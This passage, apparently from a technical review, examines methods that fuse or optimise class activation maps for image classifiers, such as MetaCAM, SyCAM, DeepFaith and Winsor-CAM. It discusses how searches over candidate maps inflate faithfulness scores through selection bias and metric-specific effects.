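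Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, had already tried to reduce sensitivity by combining explanations. They showed that the average sensitivity of a weighted mix is at most the weighted mean of its parts' sensitivities, and chose one set of weights for the whole dataset by minimising an upper limit of this kind. The limit is lowest when one method gets all the weight, so this approach selects a single method instead of fusing several. Decker and colleagues minimise the squared change itself, so the maps' fluctuations can cancel. On VGG16, their fused map had an average sensitivity of 0.424, compared with 0.515 for the best single method and 0.596 for the equal average.

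Bhatt and colleagues also wanted simpler explanations. They measure a map's complexity by the entropy of its values, after dividing each value's magnitude by the sum of all the magnitudes. Entropy is zero when only one feature has a nonzero value and highest when all features have values of equal magnitude. Averaging maps can increase entropy. For example, the maps (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have an entropy of 0, but their mean, (−0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of ln 2 (about 0.69), the maximum for two features.

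One of their remedies, a stepwise method, starts at each component map and moves towards the mean, one feature at a time, for as long as the complexity falls. It also moves from the mean towards each component map in the same way. The other remedy, region shrinking, finds the simplest blend of each pair of maps, then of each pair of those blends, and so on. For one handwritten digit, the simplest component map had a complexity of 3.688, compared with 3.575 for the stepwise method and 3.208 for region shrinking.

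Region shrinking would do nothing for most CAMs. A blend of maps with no negative values is never simpler than the simplest of those maps, so the method returns that map alone. Region shrinking can only help when the maps have positive and negative values that can cancel.

A third proposal by Bhatt and colleagues explains a case by averaging the Shapley values of the most similar training cases, giving closer ones more weight. Average sensitivity fell from 0.47 to 0.31 on hospital records and from 0.16 to 0.07 on census data. However, the comparison covers only sensitivity and complexity, and an explanation based on similar patients may miss whatever was unusual about the patient in question.

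### Opti-CAM: one weight for every channel

The optimisation can also start from the feature maps. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) gives the channels non-negative weights that add up to 1, and adjusts them for each image. At each step, it adds up the weighted feature maps, enlarges and normalises the result, masks the image with it and runs the model on the masked image. It then uses the gradient to adjust the weights so as to raise the class score.

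Optimising the weights for each image is fusion with feature maps as the components. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so there are far more weights to fit than in the approach of Decker and colleagues. Computing the score also requires a pass through the whole network after masking, so the problem is not a quadratic programme, as theirs is, and the search may stop at a local optimum.

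These results are percentages for ResNet50 on the ImageNet validation set. Average Gain, which Zhang and colleagues propose, measures how much the score rises when the image is masked.

| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher) | Average Gain (higher) | Insertion (higher) | Deletion (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.8 | 46.0 | 1.6 | 50.7 | 28.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 44.4 | 17.6 | 66.3 | 14.7 |
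| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 56.7 | 26.6 | 65.7 | 16.3 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 92.8 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 19.7 |

Opti-CAM optimises the masked image's score, and it beats the other real methods by a wide margin on all three metrics that use the masked image, though Fake-CAM has the lowest Average Drop. On insertion and deletion, Opti-CAM is worse than both Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. Average Gain does distinguish Fake-CAM from the real methods, because Fake-CAM barely raises any score, but it isn't an independent check on Opti-CAM, which is built to raise the masked image's score.

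Zhang and colleagues object that insertion and deletion favour small, compact maps. Earlier evidence suggests that insertion can favour broad maps, so the objection doesn't fully explain the poor results. On VGG16, Opti-CAM was slightly better than Grad-CAM on deletion (11.0 against 11.6), but again worse on insertion. The optimisation seems to find regions that are enough to produce a high score without ranking the pixels any better.

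In the same work, Zhang and colleagues showed VGG16 only the annotated box around the object, and Average Drop was 67.2%. When they blanked out the box and showed everything else, it was 44.0%. The sharp-edged blank areas may have affected both figures, but a map that matched the box perfectly would clearly have done badly on this test, despite localising the object well.

### Completeness and the best possible map

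So far the optimum has been the best mix of given maps. One can also ask which map has the lowest infidelity of all. The answer involves completeness, the requirement that the attributions add up to the change in the score:

I · φ = f(x) − f(x − I)

For a single fixed perturbation, infidelity is the squared difference between the two sides of the completeness equation, so it reaches its minimum of zero if and only if the map is complete.

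With several perturbations, one map usually can't satisfy all the equations. Yeh and colleagues solved this case. Setting the derivative of infidelity to zero gives

(mean of I Iᵀ) φ = mean of I · Δ

where I Iᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in I. If the table on the left can be inverted, there is exactly one best map. This is ordinary linear regression, with the perturbations as data and the map as the coefficients. Any complete method, such as Integrated Gradients, supplies a map for each perturbation whose predicted change is exactly Δ, so the best map is also a weighted average of such maps.

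For the dog classifier and its four removals, the regression gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the same values as the best mix. That map satisfies the completeness equation only for the collar, but its errors cancel because it overstates the face by 0.2 when only the face is missing and understates it by 0.2 when the tail is missing too.

Solving the regression for a real image would mean estimating about 50,000 coefficients, one per pixel. Fifty perturbations are too few to determine that many but enough to determine seven fusion weights, which is a good practical reason to fuse existing maps.

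In *Not All CAMs Are Complete*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to CAMs. They derive channel weights that minimise infidelity, prove that completeness is necessary and sufficient for this optimum, and conclude that CAM variants based on SmoothGrad can't reach it. The completeness result makes more sense as a condition on the gradient quantities used to build the weights, since the dog classifier shows that it can't mean the best map is complete for every perturbation separately.

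They introduced the method two years earlier, in *Expected Grad-CAM* (2024). It replaces Grad-CAM's gradient with an average over many blended images. For each draw, it picks a reference image from a dataset, blends it with the input in a random proportion, and computes the gradient for every cell of the feature maps. It multiplies this gradient by the layer's response to the difference between the two images. After smoothing and averaging over the draws, it averages each channel over all locations to get one weight per channel, and uses these weights in the usual CAM formula.

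The blending counters saturation. For a classifier that outputs min(1, A + B), where A and B are the strengths of two patches, the gradient for each patch is 0 when A = B = 1. As both patches fade in together from blank, the gradient is 1 until each reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. Its average is 0.5, so both patches get credit.

On VGG16, Buono and colleagues report an infidelity of 4.99 for Expected Grad-CAM and 8.12 for Grad-CAM. The other methods fit the theory less well. Integrated Grad-CAM, which builds on a complete method, had the worst score of the ten, 8.92. Smooth Grad-CAM++, a SmoothGrad variant, scored 7.50, better than Grad-CAM++ at 7.98. One likely reason is that averaging each channel over its locations and applying the ReLU both break completeness, even if the gradients satisfy it. HiResCAM, which skips the averaging, had the second-best score, 5.73.

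Completeness is also easy to fake. If the only perturbation blanks out the whole dog picture and the score falls by 0.9, any map whose values add up to 0.9 is optimal, including one that puts everything on the collar. In *Soft Local Completeness*, Haddad (2025) objects more generally that one can rescale any map afterwards so that its values add up correctly, and that this explains nothing. Several respected methods aren't complete but still give faithful explanations and pass sanity checks, so Haddad considers completeness neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about infidelity, but it does dispute how much infidelity matters.

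### The perturbation decides which map is best

Yeh and colleagues also proved that different perturbations make different well-known methods optimal. If each perturbation changes one pixel by a tiny amount, the gradient has the lowest infidelity. If each perturbation blanks out one pixel, the best map records how far the score falls when each pixel is removed. If the perturbations remove random sets of pixels, with probabilities taken from game theory, Shapley values are best.

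Optimising the weights therefore can't settle a disagreement between methods that measure different quantities. The result depends on the choice of perturbation, and a user may not notice that this choice decides between the methods. Decker and colleagues blurred a fifth of the image at a time, which suits finding which large regions matter. The same optimiser with single-pixel changes would favour other maps. Yeh and colleagues use square regions for images. They argue that removing scattered pixels loses little information, because the surrounding pixels reveal what was there.

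### Errors that all the maps share

A weighted average with non-negative weights lies between the lowest and highest values in the component maps at every pixel, so if every component wrongly highlights a region, the fused map will too, whatever the weights. Decker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a varied set of methods.

Different CAMs can share the same error. Taimeskhanov (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a VGG-like network on ImageNet that could not use the lower part of its input. CAM-based methods still highlighted a large portion of that area in test images that combined pictures of the same class. Using a single weight per channel can cause this error, because a channel that matters in the upper part gets the same weight wherever else its filter responds.

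A component map that leaves the unseen area dark would help, and giving it more weight would lower infidelity, since perturbing that area doesn't change the score. But each fusion weight applies to a whole map. Removing all the false heat would require a weight of zero for every map that contains it, which would also remove whatever is correct elsewhere in those maps.

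## Can the best map be picked by its score?

A blend keeps part of every bad map that gets a positive weight. The alternative is to compute candidate maps, score each on a faithfulness test and keep only the one that scores highest. Union-CAM's last step does this with two candidates, while other methods search through hundreds or thousands. The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is that the top map scored well by chance or only because it suits the test.

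### MetaCAM: a search for every image

MetaCAM, by Kaczmarek and colleagues, rescales each component map to run from 0 to 1, adds the maps up, keeps the top k% of pixels and sets the rest to zero:

M(p) = Σⱼ eⱼ(p) if p is among the top k% of pixels, and 0 otherwise

They considered an average weighted by each map's ROAD score, but rejected it because poor maps would still have some influence. Their own rule also leaves poor maps some influence, since it includes them in the sum. It also doesn't require the "consensus" they describe. With nine maps, a pixel with a value of 1 in five maps and 0 in the other four has a sum of 5, so it ranks above a pixel with a value of 0.5 in all nine, which has a sum of 4.5.

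The ROAD score also determines k, separately for each combination of image, class and network. The version used here is half the difference between the network's output after removing the least important pixels and its output after removing the most important ones, so it can't exceed 0.5 when the outputs are probabilities. The best k was usually between 15 and 45, but no single value worked for every image.

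The search also covers which methods to include. Eleven methods allow 2,048 combinations, which would take too long to test, so Kaczmarek and colleagues sorted nine of them into six groups and switched whole groups on or off:

- HiResCAM and an elementwise Grad-CAM
- Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++
- XGrad-CAM
- Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM
- LayerCAM
- FullGrad, which is not a CAM method and uses gradients from the whole network

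This gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations, one of them empty. Trying every whole number k from 15 to 45 with the other 63 would produce 1,953 candidate maps per image.

Many of these candidates would be nearly the same, because several of the methods produce matching maps at the last convolutional layer of ResNet152 and DenseNet161, the two networks Kaczmarek and colleagues used. If the maps came from that layer, the nine methods produced about five distinct maps, two of them three times each.

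Kaczmarek and colleagues measured how much each group mattered by adding up how far the scores of the combinations that included it were above or below the median. Groups that helped on some images hurt on others. This may mean that each image needs its own combination, but noise in the scores would produce the same pattern.

### Why did a random map help?

Most surprisingly, adding poor maps raised the best combination's ROAD score for one photograph of a cat and a dog, with DenseNet161 and the class "cat". The score rose from 0.295 to 0.314 with a map of random noise and to 0.393 with Eigen-CAM, although Eigen-CAM highlighted the dog and had a negative score by itself. The best k fell from 19 to 15 with the random map and to 10 with Eigen-CAM.

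The random map must have changed which pixels ranked highest. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a bad map forces MetaCAM to narrow its output to the pixels with the most agreement, but narrowing alone can't explain the gain. Without the random map, the search could already have chosen k = 15, and it found a higher score at k = 19. Noise reorders pixels with similar sums regardless of what the model used, so on average it should make a good ranking slightly worse, though a particular random map can still improve the score by luck.

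The search over thresholds may instead be exploiting the metric. ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels. A threshold keeps the order of the surviving pixels and ties all the others at zero, so it can change the score only through how the test handles ties. With k = 10, 90% of the pixels are tied. To remove the "most important" 20%, the test has to take the top 10% and then either choose arbitrarily among the tied pixels or treat them all alike. If it removes all the tied pixels together as the "least important", it measures how well the top 10% alone supports the prediction, regardless of how the map originally ranked the other pixels.

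Discarding the order of the lower pixels can be a real improvement if that order was misleading, for example because the maps also cover the dog. Kaczmarek and colleagues found that thresholding also raised the score of each individual method, usually with a peak between 10% and 30%. Their main comparison is therefore unfair, because it sets MetaCAM's 0.393 against scores of −0.101 to 0.172 for individual methods without a threshold. MetaCAM still had the highest peak with each method at its best threshold, but it also benefited from a search over combinations.

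An experiment could separate the two explanations by fixing the combination and trying every k with and without the extra map, using hundreds of images and many different random maps. It would break ties at random many times and compare the chosen maps on a test not used to choose them, such as infidelity or ROAD with a different filling. The gain should persist if bad maps really help to isolate the evidence, but shrink or disappear if the search is exploiting the metric.

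### Why the winner's score is too high

Even an honest search overstates how good its winner is. Suppose that 11 maps are equally faithful and all have a true score of 0.15, but each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 11 such measurements lies on average 1.59 standard deviations above the truth, so the winner scores about

0.15 + 1.59 × 0.05 ≈ 0.23

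The search appears to have improved on the typical map by half, although the maps are all equally good. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this selection bias in decision analysis, where people choose the option with the highest estimated value. It grows with the number of candidates:

| Equally good candidates | Average excess, in standard deviations | Winner's average score |
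|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| 11 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| 63 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| 1,953 | 3.43 | 0.32 |

The table assumes independent errors. MetaCAM's candidates overlap heavily, so their bias would be smaller than these figures suggest.

Noise also makes the search pick the wrong map. If one of the 11 maps has a true score of 0.20 and the others have 0.15, the search picks the better map only about one time in three. Averaging 25 independent measurements of each map would reduce the standard deviation to 0.01, and the search would then almost always pick the better map.

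Measuring the winner again on data that the search didn't use corrects the inflated score. In the example with 11 equal maps, a fresh measurement of the winner averages 0.15. A method that chooses a map for each image can select the map with one set of perturbations and score it with another, as Decker and colleagues did with their fitted weights. A method that chooses one formula for all images can select the formula on some images and score it on others.

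### A real gain that doesn't carry over

Testing the winning map on new images doesn't help if it scores well for the wrong reason. If Fake-CAM, the map that hides only one corner of the image, were among the candidates, it would win on Average Drop with both the original images and new ones. It would have this advantage only on metrics that reward showing nearly the whole image.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models this problem as

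measure = goal + error

When a score's errors are normally distributed, higher scores still tend to go with better results on the goal. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, higher scores go with worse results at the top of the range, and choosing the highest score makes the result worse. In a search over maps, a few candidates like Fake-CAM, whose scores are far too high, could have that effect. Removing such candidates before the search may therefore help more than measuring every candidate more precisely.

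*Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that insertion and deletion tests rank methods very differently depending on what replaces the removed pixels. The best-scoring map with blurring may not be the best with black patches, however many images the test uses. Shanklin and colleagues proved that changing the score can also reverse a ranking.

*BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) makes a separate map for each metric. Its method resembles Integrated Gradients but works on the network's internal layers, and it draws baselines at random from five types, such as blur, noise and training images. During training, it learns which type of baseline tends to score well on the chosen metric for a given kind of image. For a new image, it computes maps from several baselines and layers, then keeps the one with the best score.

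Barkan and colleagues report that BEE beat 13 other methods on eight metrics and five networks. Part of this success is automatic, because BEE selects its map using the candidates' scores on the test image. A fairer comparison would give every other method the same number of attempts. The eight metrics can also produce up to eight different "best" maps of the same prediction, so a user must choose a metric before choosing a map.

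Researchers can make a similar selection without noticing. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) points out that researchers must choose at least three settings for a faithfulness metric, which makes manipulation more likely. Three settings with two options each give eight versions of a test. If two methods are equally good and the eight results are independent, a researcher's own method has a 99.6% chance of winning at least one version. Real results are correlated, so the chance is lower. Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the settings before the comparison.

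### SyCAM: searching for a formula

A search can also choose one formula for a whole set of images. *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) presented SyCAM, which searches for the channel weights wₖ that do best on a metric chosen by the user. It builds these from the weights of Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, and from versions of Grad-CAM's weights that keep only the 5, 10, 20 or 50 largest. A set of rules, called a grammar, allows adding two formulas, doubling one and adding another, multiplying two, or setting negative weights to zero.

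The program combines the building blocks into longer and longer formulas. To save time, it drops any formula that has the same score as an earlier one on a small set of images. It tests each remaining formula on 100 images, then 1,000, then the full set, and stops early if the formula does badly. A formula replaces the current best only if its average score is higher and it scores higher on at least half of the images. The second condition prevents a few extreme images from deciding the result. Three rounds of combination produce about 1,000 formulas and a fourth would produce more than a million, so the search ends after a fixed time, usually 24 hours.

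Many of the formulas SyCAM can build are fusions, since adding two methods' channel weights amounts to adding their maps. But SyCAM doesn't put the weights on a common scale first, so a formula with "4 × Grad-CAM" doesn't necessarily give Grad-CAM the most influence.

In a first test, Luque-Cerpa and colleagues used Average Drop as the target, with VGG16 and 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007. Grad-CAM scored 30.4% (lower is better). A search limited to gradients lowered this to 20.5% by setting negative weights to zero. They identify this formula with Grad-CAM++, but the match is loose, because the formula averages each channel's gradients before discarding negative values, whereas the positive-gradient form of Grad-CAM++ discards them first. When the search could use all the building blocks, it produced the sum of Score-CAM's and Ablation-CAM's weights, which scored 15.6%. Score-CAM alone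 scored 16.2%, so nearly all of the further improvement came from an existing method.

The main tests used ResNet50, VGG-16 and VGG-19 on 3,925 images from ten ImageNet classes, with modified versions of insertion and deletion for which higher is better. Each test swaps grid cells one at a time between the image and a blurred copy. These are the results for 30 cells:

| Target and network | Best existing method | Its score | SyCAM's score | Formula that SyCAM found |
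|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 0.6075 | 0.6079 | Grad-CAM + its 10 largest weights |
| Deletion, VGG-16 | Ablation-CAM | 0.3523 | 0.3579 | 4 × Grad-CAM + its 5 largest weights + Score-CAM + Ablation-CAM |
| Deletion, VGG-19 | Ablation-CAM | 0.3454 | 0.3454 | Ablation-CAM |
| Insertion, ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 0.5435 | 0.5435 | Grad-CAM |
| Insertion, VGG-16 | Score-CAM | 0.1422 | 0.1422 | Score-CAM |
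| Insertion, VGG-19 | Score-CAM | 0.1422 | 0.1424 | 2 × Grad-CAM + its positive weights + Score-CAM |

SyCAM's search returned exactly Score-CAM's weights when the target was insertion on VGG-16. It returned them again on both VGG networks when the test used only 10 cells. SyCAM found an existing method in five of the 12 settings, and its largest improvement over the best existing method in any setting was 2.6%.

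A metric seems to favour methods that measure something similar. Score-CAM and insertion both reward regions that raise the score when they are visible. Ablation-CAM measures the effect of removing something, as deletion does, and it was the best existing method for deletion on both VGG networks. A search guided by insertion may therefore have selected Score-CAM because of this similarity, which would make the result weaker evidence that Score-CAM is more faithful in general.

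Luque-Cerpa and colleagues don't describe a separate set of test images, so the scores probably include some selection bias. Suppose the score difference between two equally good formulas has a standard deviation of 0.05 from image to image. Over 3,925 images, the average difference then has a standard deviation of 0.0008, and the best of 1,000 independent formulas would appear to lead by about 0.0026 by chance. That is more than SyCAM's lead in most settings, though less than its leads of about 0.005 for deletion on VGG-16. The 0.05 is an invented figure and the formulas are far from independent, but a lead of 0.0002 clearly needs to be tested on new images.

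Luque-Cerpa and colleagues also searched for a separate formula for each of the ten classes on ResNet50. These formulas raised the average score by at most 0.0012 in three of four settings and lowered it from 0.3619 to 0.3584 in the fourth. Each class had only about 390 images and a tenth of the search time, so the formulas were shorter and the selection bias could be larger.

The last experiment optimized for overlap with the infected areas that experts had marked on 2,913 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. SyCAM placed 16.1% of the map's heat inside those areas, compared with 15.7% for Grad-CAM. The selected formula raised Grad-CAM's weights to the fifth power, which turns weights of 1 and 0.5 into 1 and 0.03, so a few channels dominate the map.

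This experiment shows how selection can make a map less useful as an explanation. On one X-ray, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM highlighted an area outside the patient's body, while SyCAM's map was more concentrated on the infection. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues treat this as an improvement, though they acknowledge that such metrics assume the model uses the marked area. If the classifier was using something outside the body, the search selected a formula that hid the kind of fault people use CAMs to find.

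### DeepFaith: training on the maps that pass

DeepFaith, introduced by Guo and colleagues in August 2025, selects maps to use as training data. For images, it starts with maps from 14 methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. It removes near-duplicates, so that a family of related methods can't dominate, and scores the remaining maps on ten faithfulness metrics. A map stays in the training set only if it scores above roughly the bottom seventh on every metric. If the metrics were independent, about a quarter of the maps would pass.

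Filtering maps on ten metrics is harder to exploit than picking the map with the best score on one. Fake-CAM might pass a test that favours broad maps but would probably fail a deletion test. However, the filter also rejects a map that scores very well on nine metrics and poorly on the tenth, even if the poor score comes from a flaw in the metric rather than in the map.

Guo and colleagues then train a neural network, the explainer, to produce maps directly from images. At first, it learns mainly to imitate the maps that passed the filter. Training then gradually shifts its emphasis to a second objective, which rewards a high faithfulness correlation.

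The explainer is meant to approximate the map that, according to the paper's theorem, is optimal on all ten metrics at once. But the theorem depends on the existence of such a map, which is only assumed in the paper's first proposition. The dog classifier has no such map, so the theorem provides no ground truth for it. Even where an ideal map exists, training is not guaranteed to find it.

A map that was optimal on every metric would rank first on all ten, but DeepFaith's average rank ranged from 1.8 to 4.4 across the 12 tasks. This was still the best average rank on every task, with ties on two involving news articles. On retinal scans with the DeiT network, DeepFaith had a faithfulness correlation of 0.217, compared with 0.479 for Score-CAM, but it did better on most of the other metrics. The appendix also gives identical figures for two different tasks, one with retinal scans and one with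 ImageNet photographs, so at least one set must be wrong.

Imitating existing methods helped more than expected from the theory. On ImageNet with DeiT, the explainer's deletion score (lower is better) was 0.185 with imitation alone, 0.380 with the correlation objective alone, and 0.127 with both. The correlation objective, which the theorem supports, seems to work only after imitation has given the explainer a good starting point.

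Guo and colleagues tested the explainer on images they hadn't used for training, which guards against selection bias. But they filtered the training maps with the same ten metrics they used for the final comparison. The tests therefore show that the explainer learned to do well on those metrics, but not whether it would do well on other metrics.

Once trained, the explainer needs about 3 milliseconds per image on this task, compared with 14 for Grad-CAM, because it no longer runs the classifier. But this also makes it less faithful. The explainer would fail the weight randomisation test, because its maps would stay the same until it was retrained for the altered classifier. Any ordinary update to the classifier would cause the same problem.

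## Which layers should be combined, and when does it help?

Nearly all the component maps so far came from a single layer, usually the last, so combining them could not show detail finer than one cell of that layer's grid. Maps from earlier layers can add finer detail. In a ResNet-50, the grid shrinks from 112 by 112 cells near the input to 7 by 7 at the end. But while the late filters respond to things that separate one class from another, the early filters respond to edges and textures that occur in pictures of every class, so an early map may outline the dog, the sofa and the window frame equally sharply.

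### How many cells an object fills

An object that covers a share ρ of the image fills about

n = ρ × H × W

cells of a grid with H rows and W columns.

| Share of the image | 7 by 7 grid | 14 by 14 grid | 28 by 28 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.7 | 2.7 | 11 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 9.8 | 39 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 39 | 157 |
| 44% | 22 | 86 | 345 |

A dog that covers 5% of a photograph fills about 2.5 cells of the 7 by 7 grid. A map on that grid can show roughly where the dog is, but not whether the model used its face or its tail. On the 28 by 28 grid the dog fills about 39 cells, enough to tell the face from the tail. The finer map is slightly less precise than it looks, because a filter's response in each cell depends on a larger patch of the image than the cell covers.

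### FullGrad: adding up the whole network

FullGrad, from 2019, uses every layer. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, started from an exact identity. In a ReLU network without biases (the constants that filters add to their output), doubling the input doubles the score, so the score equals the sum of each input value times its gradient. With biases, it is

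score = Σ xᵢ · (gradient for xᵢ) + Σ bⱼ · (gradient for bⱼ)

In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the output is 1 but the gradient for x is 0, so the input gets no credit. The identity assigns the whole score to the first bias, the 1 outside the ReLU. In practice, the biases also include the running averages stored in batch normalisation layers, which they found were often much larger than the ordinary biases.

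A convolutional filter adds its bias at every location, so bias times gradient gives a grid for each channel. FullGrad adds all these grids to the map for the input:

map = ψ(image × gradient) + Σ over layers and channels ψ(bias × gradient)

The function ψ takes absolute values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and enlarges the grid to image size. Sarpong and Commey list FullGrad as complete, but this is true only of the identity, and Srinivas and Fleuret themselves call the map approximate. The absolute values turn evidence against the class into evidence for it, and the rescaling gives a channel that contributed 0.01 to the score the same peak as one that contributed 5. A layer's influence then depends partly on its number of channels, which in VGG-16 increases from 64 at the start to 512 at the end.

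The identity also applies when a layer's feature maps are treated as the input to the rest of the network. The score is then the sum of gradient times activation at that layer, plus the contributions of the later biases. HiResCAM's values before the ReLU are exactly these products, summed over the channels. Its maps at two layers are therefore two breakdowns of the same score at different resolutions, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

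### LayerCAM and Integrative CAM: weighted sums

Grad-CAM's single weight per channel works badly in early layers. An edge filter responds all over the image, and one positive weight highlights every edge it found. LayerCAM's separate weight for each location avoids this, which is why Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, could draw usable maps at several depths and merge them. In its simplest form the fusion is

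L(p) = Σ over layers (enlarged LayerCAM map of that layer at p)

*Integrative CAM* (Singh, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) describes the rule as an average, which ranks the pixels in the same order as the sum. In *Poly-CAM*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) ran LayerCAM for comparison, using one layer for each change of resolution and rescaling the first two. Gradients from early layers also add noise. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) attributes the noise in intermediate maps to "shattered" gradients, which change erratically from place to place, and replaces the gradients with relevance scores passed backwards through the network.

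Singh and colleagues object that a plain average gives a useless layer as much say as a useful one. Integrative CAM scores each layer from its gradients and activations, using the image and several noisy, partly masked copies of it. It ranks the layers, keeps the top ones until they account for 95% of the total score, and weights each in proportion:

L(p) = Σ (layer's score / total score of the layers kept) × (layer's map at p)

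Each layer's map also includes a bias term. In the version Singh and colleagues prefer, this term adds the same amount at every location in a channel, so it can't change which locations rank highest before any negative values are removed.

For one ImageNet photograph, the method gave the last block of a ResNet-50 a weight of 0.059, the tenth highest, and gave the highest weight, 0.086, to an intermediate block. Singh and colleagues conclude that earlier layers can shape the model's perception more than the last. But the earlier layers' output reaches the classifier only through the last layer, so the layers don't each contribute a separate share of the decision. The weights were also fairly even. The method kept 15 of the 16 blocks, with weights from 0.046 to 0.086, and equal weights would have been 0.067.

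The main evidence for the method is a survey in which ten people picked the map that best represented the target object in each of 50 images. Integrative CAM got 48.8% of the total score and LayerCAM 22.7%. Singh and colleagues chose the images on which the model was most confident, from five classes it recognised especially well. Because people judged the maps by how well they represented the object, the survey measured how plausible the maps looked, not how faithful they were.

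### Poly-CAM: late maps set the amount, early maps the detail

Adding an early map can put heat on an edge that has nothing to do with the class. Poly-CAM prevents this by multiplying. It starts with a CAM at the last layer and works backwards, refining the map Pₗ₊₁ from the later layer with the CAM of layer l:

Pₗ = LNorm(CAMₗ) × enlarged Pₗ₊₁

LNorm divides each cell of the early CAM by the average of its block, the group of cells that corresponds to one cell of the later grid. Suppose a late cell has the value 0.8, and the four early cells beneath it have the values 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their average is 2, so LNorm gives 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives refined values of 1.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, which still average 0.8. (Bilinear enlargement blurs this slightly at the edges of a block.) The early layer only affects how the heat is distributed within each block, so it can't recover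 evidence in a region that the late map leaves dark. If the late map is wrong, Poly-CAM reproduces the error in finer detail.

Poly-CAM doesn't use gradients. One version weights each channel by the class score when only the regions that channel highlights are visible, as Score-CAM does. Another uses the drop in the score when those regions are hidden, and a third combines the two. The weights must be computed at every layer used, and the five layers used on VGG-16 have 1,472 channels in total. The first two versions therefore each need about that many extra forward passes, and the third needs about twice as many.

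### Winsor-CAM: limiting the loudest layers

Winsor-CAM takes the opposite approach and uses plain Grad-CAM at every convolutional layer. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, were concerned that a few layers with extreme weights would dominate the sum. Their method has six steps:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map at each layer.
2. Enlarge all the maps to the finest grid.
3. Give each layer a score s, the mean (or maximum) of its channel weights, with negative scores set to zero.
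4. Lower every score above the p-th percentile of the positive scores to that percentile. The user chooses p.
5. Convert the positive scores to weights between 0.1 and 1.
6. Multiply each map by its layer's weight and add them up.

The formula for the fifth step is

weight = 0.1 + 0.9 × (clipped s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

where the highest score is the one before clipping. If three layers score 1, 2 and 11, their weights without clipping (p = 100) are 0.1, 0.19 and 1. At p = 50 the limit is the median, 2, and the weights become 0.1, 0.19 and 0.19. At p = 0 all three get 0.1, so the result is a plain average of the layers with positive scores. The formulas don't put the maps themselves on a common scale first, so a layer with large activations can still dominate with a small weight.

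Wall and colleagues report that Winsor-CAM overlapped annotated objects by 46.8% (IoU) on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, against 39.0% for Grad-CAM. To get that figure, they tried 11 values of p on every image and kept the one that best matched the annotated outline. They did the same separately for each of the other scores, so no single setting has to produce all the reported results. The fixed settings are the fairer test. These are the figures for the network DenseNet121 on correctly classified images:

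| Map | Overlap (higher is better) | Insertion (higher) | Deletion (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.390 | 0.623 | 0.242 |
| FullGrad | 0.433 | 0.588 | 0.251 |
| Plain average of all layers | 0.428 | 0.648 | 0.207 |
| Winsor-CAM, p = 0 | 0.442 | 0.643 | 0.208 |
| Winsor-CAM, p = 70 | 0.445 | 0.638 | 0.213 |
| Winsor-CAM, p = 100 | 0.443 | 0.637 | 0.215 |
| Winsor-CAM, best p for each image and score | 0.468 | 0.656 | 0.197 |

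Winsor-CAM's layer weights improved localisation a little. On insertion and deletion, which measure faithfulness, the plain average scores better than Winsor-CAM at any fixed p.

Most of the gain from averaging came without any finer grid. DenseNet121 groups its layers into four dense blocks, and every layer in the last block has the same 7 by 7 grid. Averaging only that block raised the overlap to 0.425 and insertion to 0.640. The likely reason is specific to DenseNets. DenseNet121's last convolutional layer by itself produces only 32 of the 1,024 feature maps that reach the classifier, and earlier layers supply the rest, so a Grad-CAM map of that layer alone would leave out most of the model's final features.

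DenseNet121 was also the most favourable of the six networks. The plain average improved deletion over the last layer alone on five of the six, but it improved insertion on only two. On EfficientNet-B0, the average was worse than the last layer on every score, and overlap fell from 0.398 to 0.280.

On pictures of polyps from the PolypGen dataset, adding fine grids did harm. These are plain averages for DenseNet121:

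| Layers averaged | Overlap (higher is better) | Insertion (higher) | Deletion (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.313 | 0.768 | 0.461 |
| Last dense block | 0.341 | 0.793 | 0.423 |
| Last two blocks | 0.293 | 0.796 | 0.485 |
| Last three blocks | 0.273 | 0.789 | 0.523 |
| All layers | 0.265 | 0.793 | 0.530 |

Winsor-CAM recovered some of this loss, but clipping contributed little. At p = 0, where the method only drops the layers without a positive score, the overlap rose from 0.265 to 0.325. It reached 0.344 with unclipped weights and 0.348 with the best fixed setting, p = 90.

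Wall and colleagues present p as a control that experts could lower to see textures and raise to see larger structures. This is useful for exploring a network, but a radiologist who adjusts p until the map highlights the lesion is choosing the map that looks right, and would do the same even if the model had used something else.

### SVD-Fusion CAM: a simplified weight for every location

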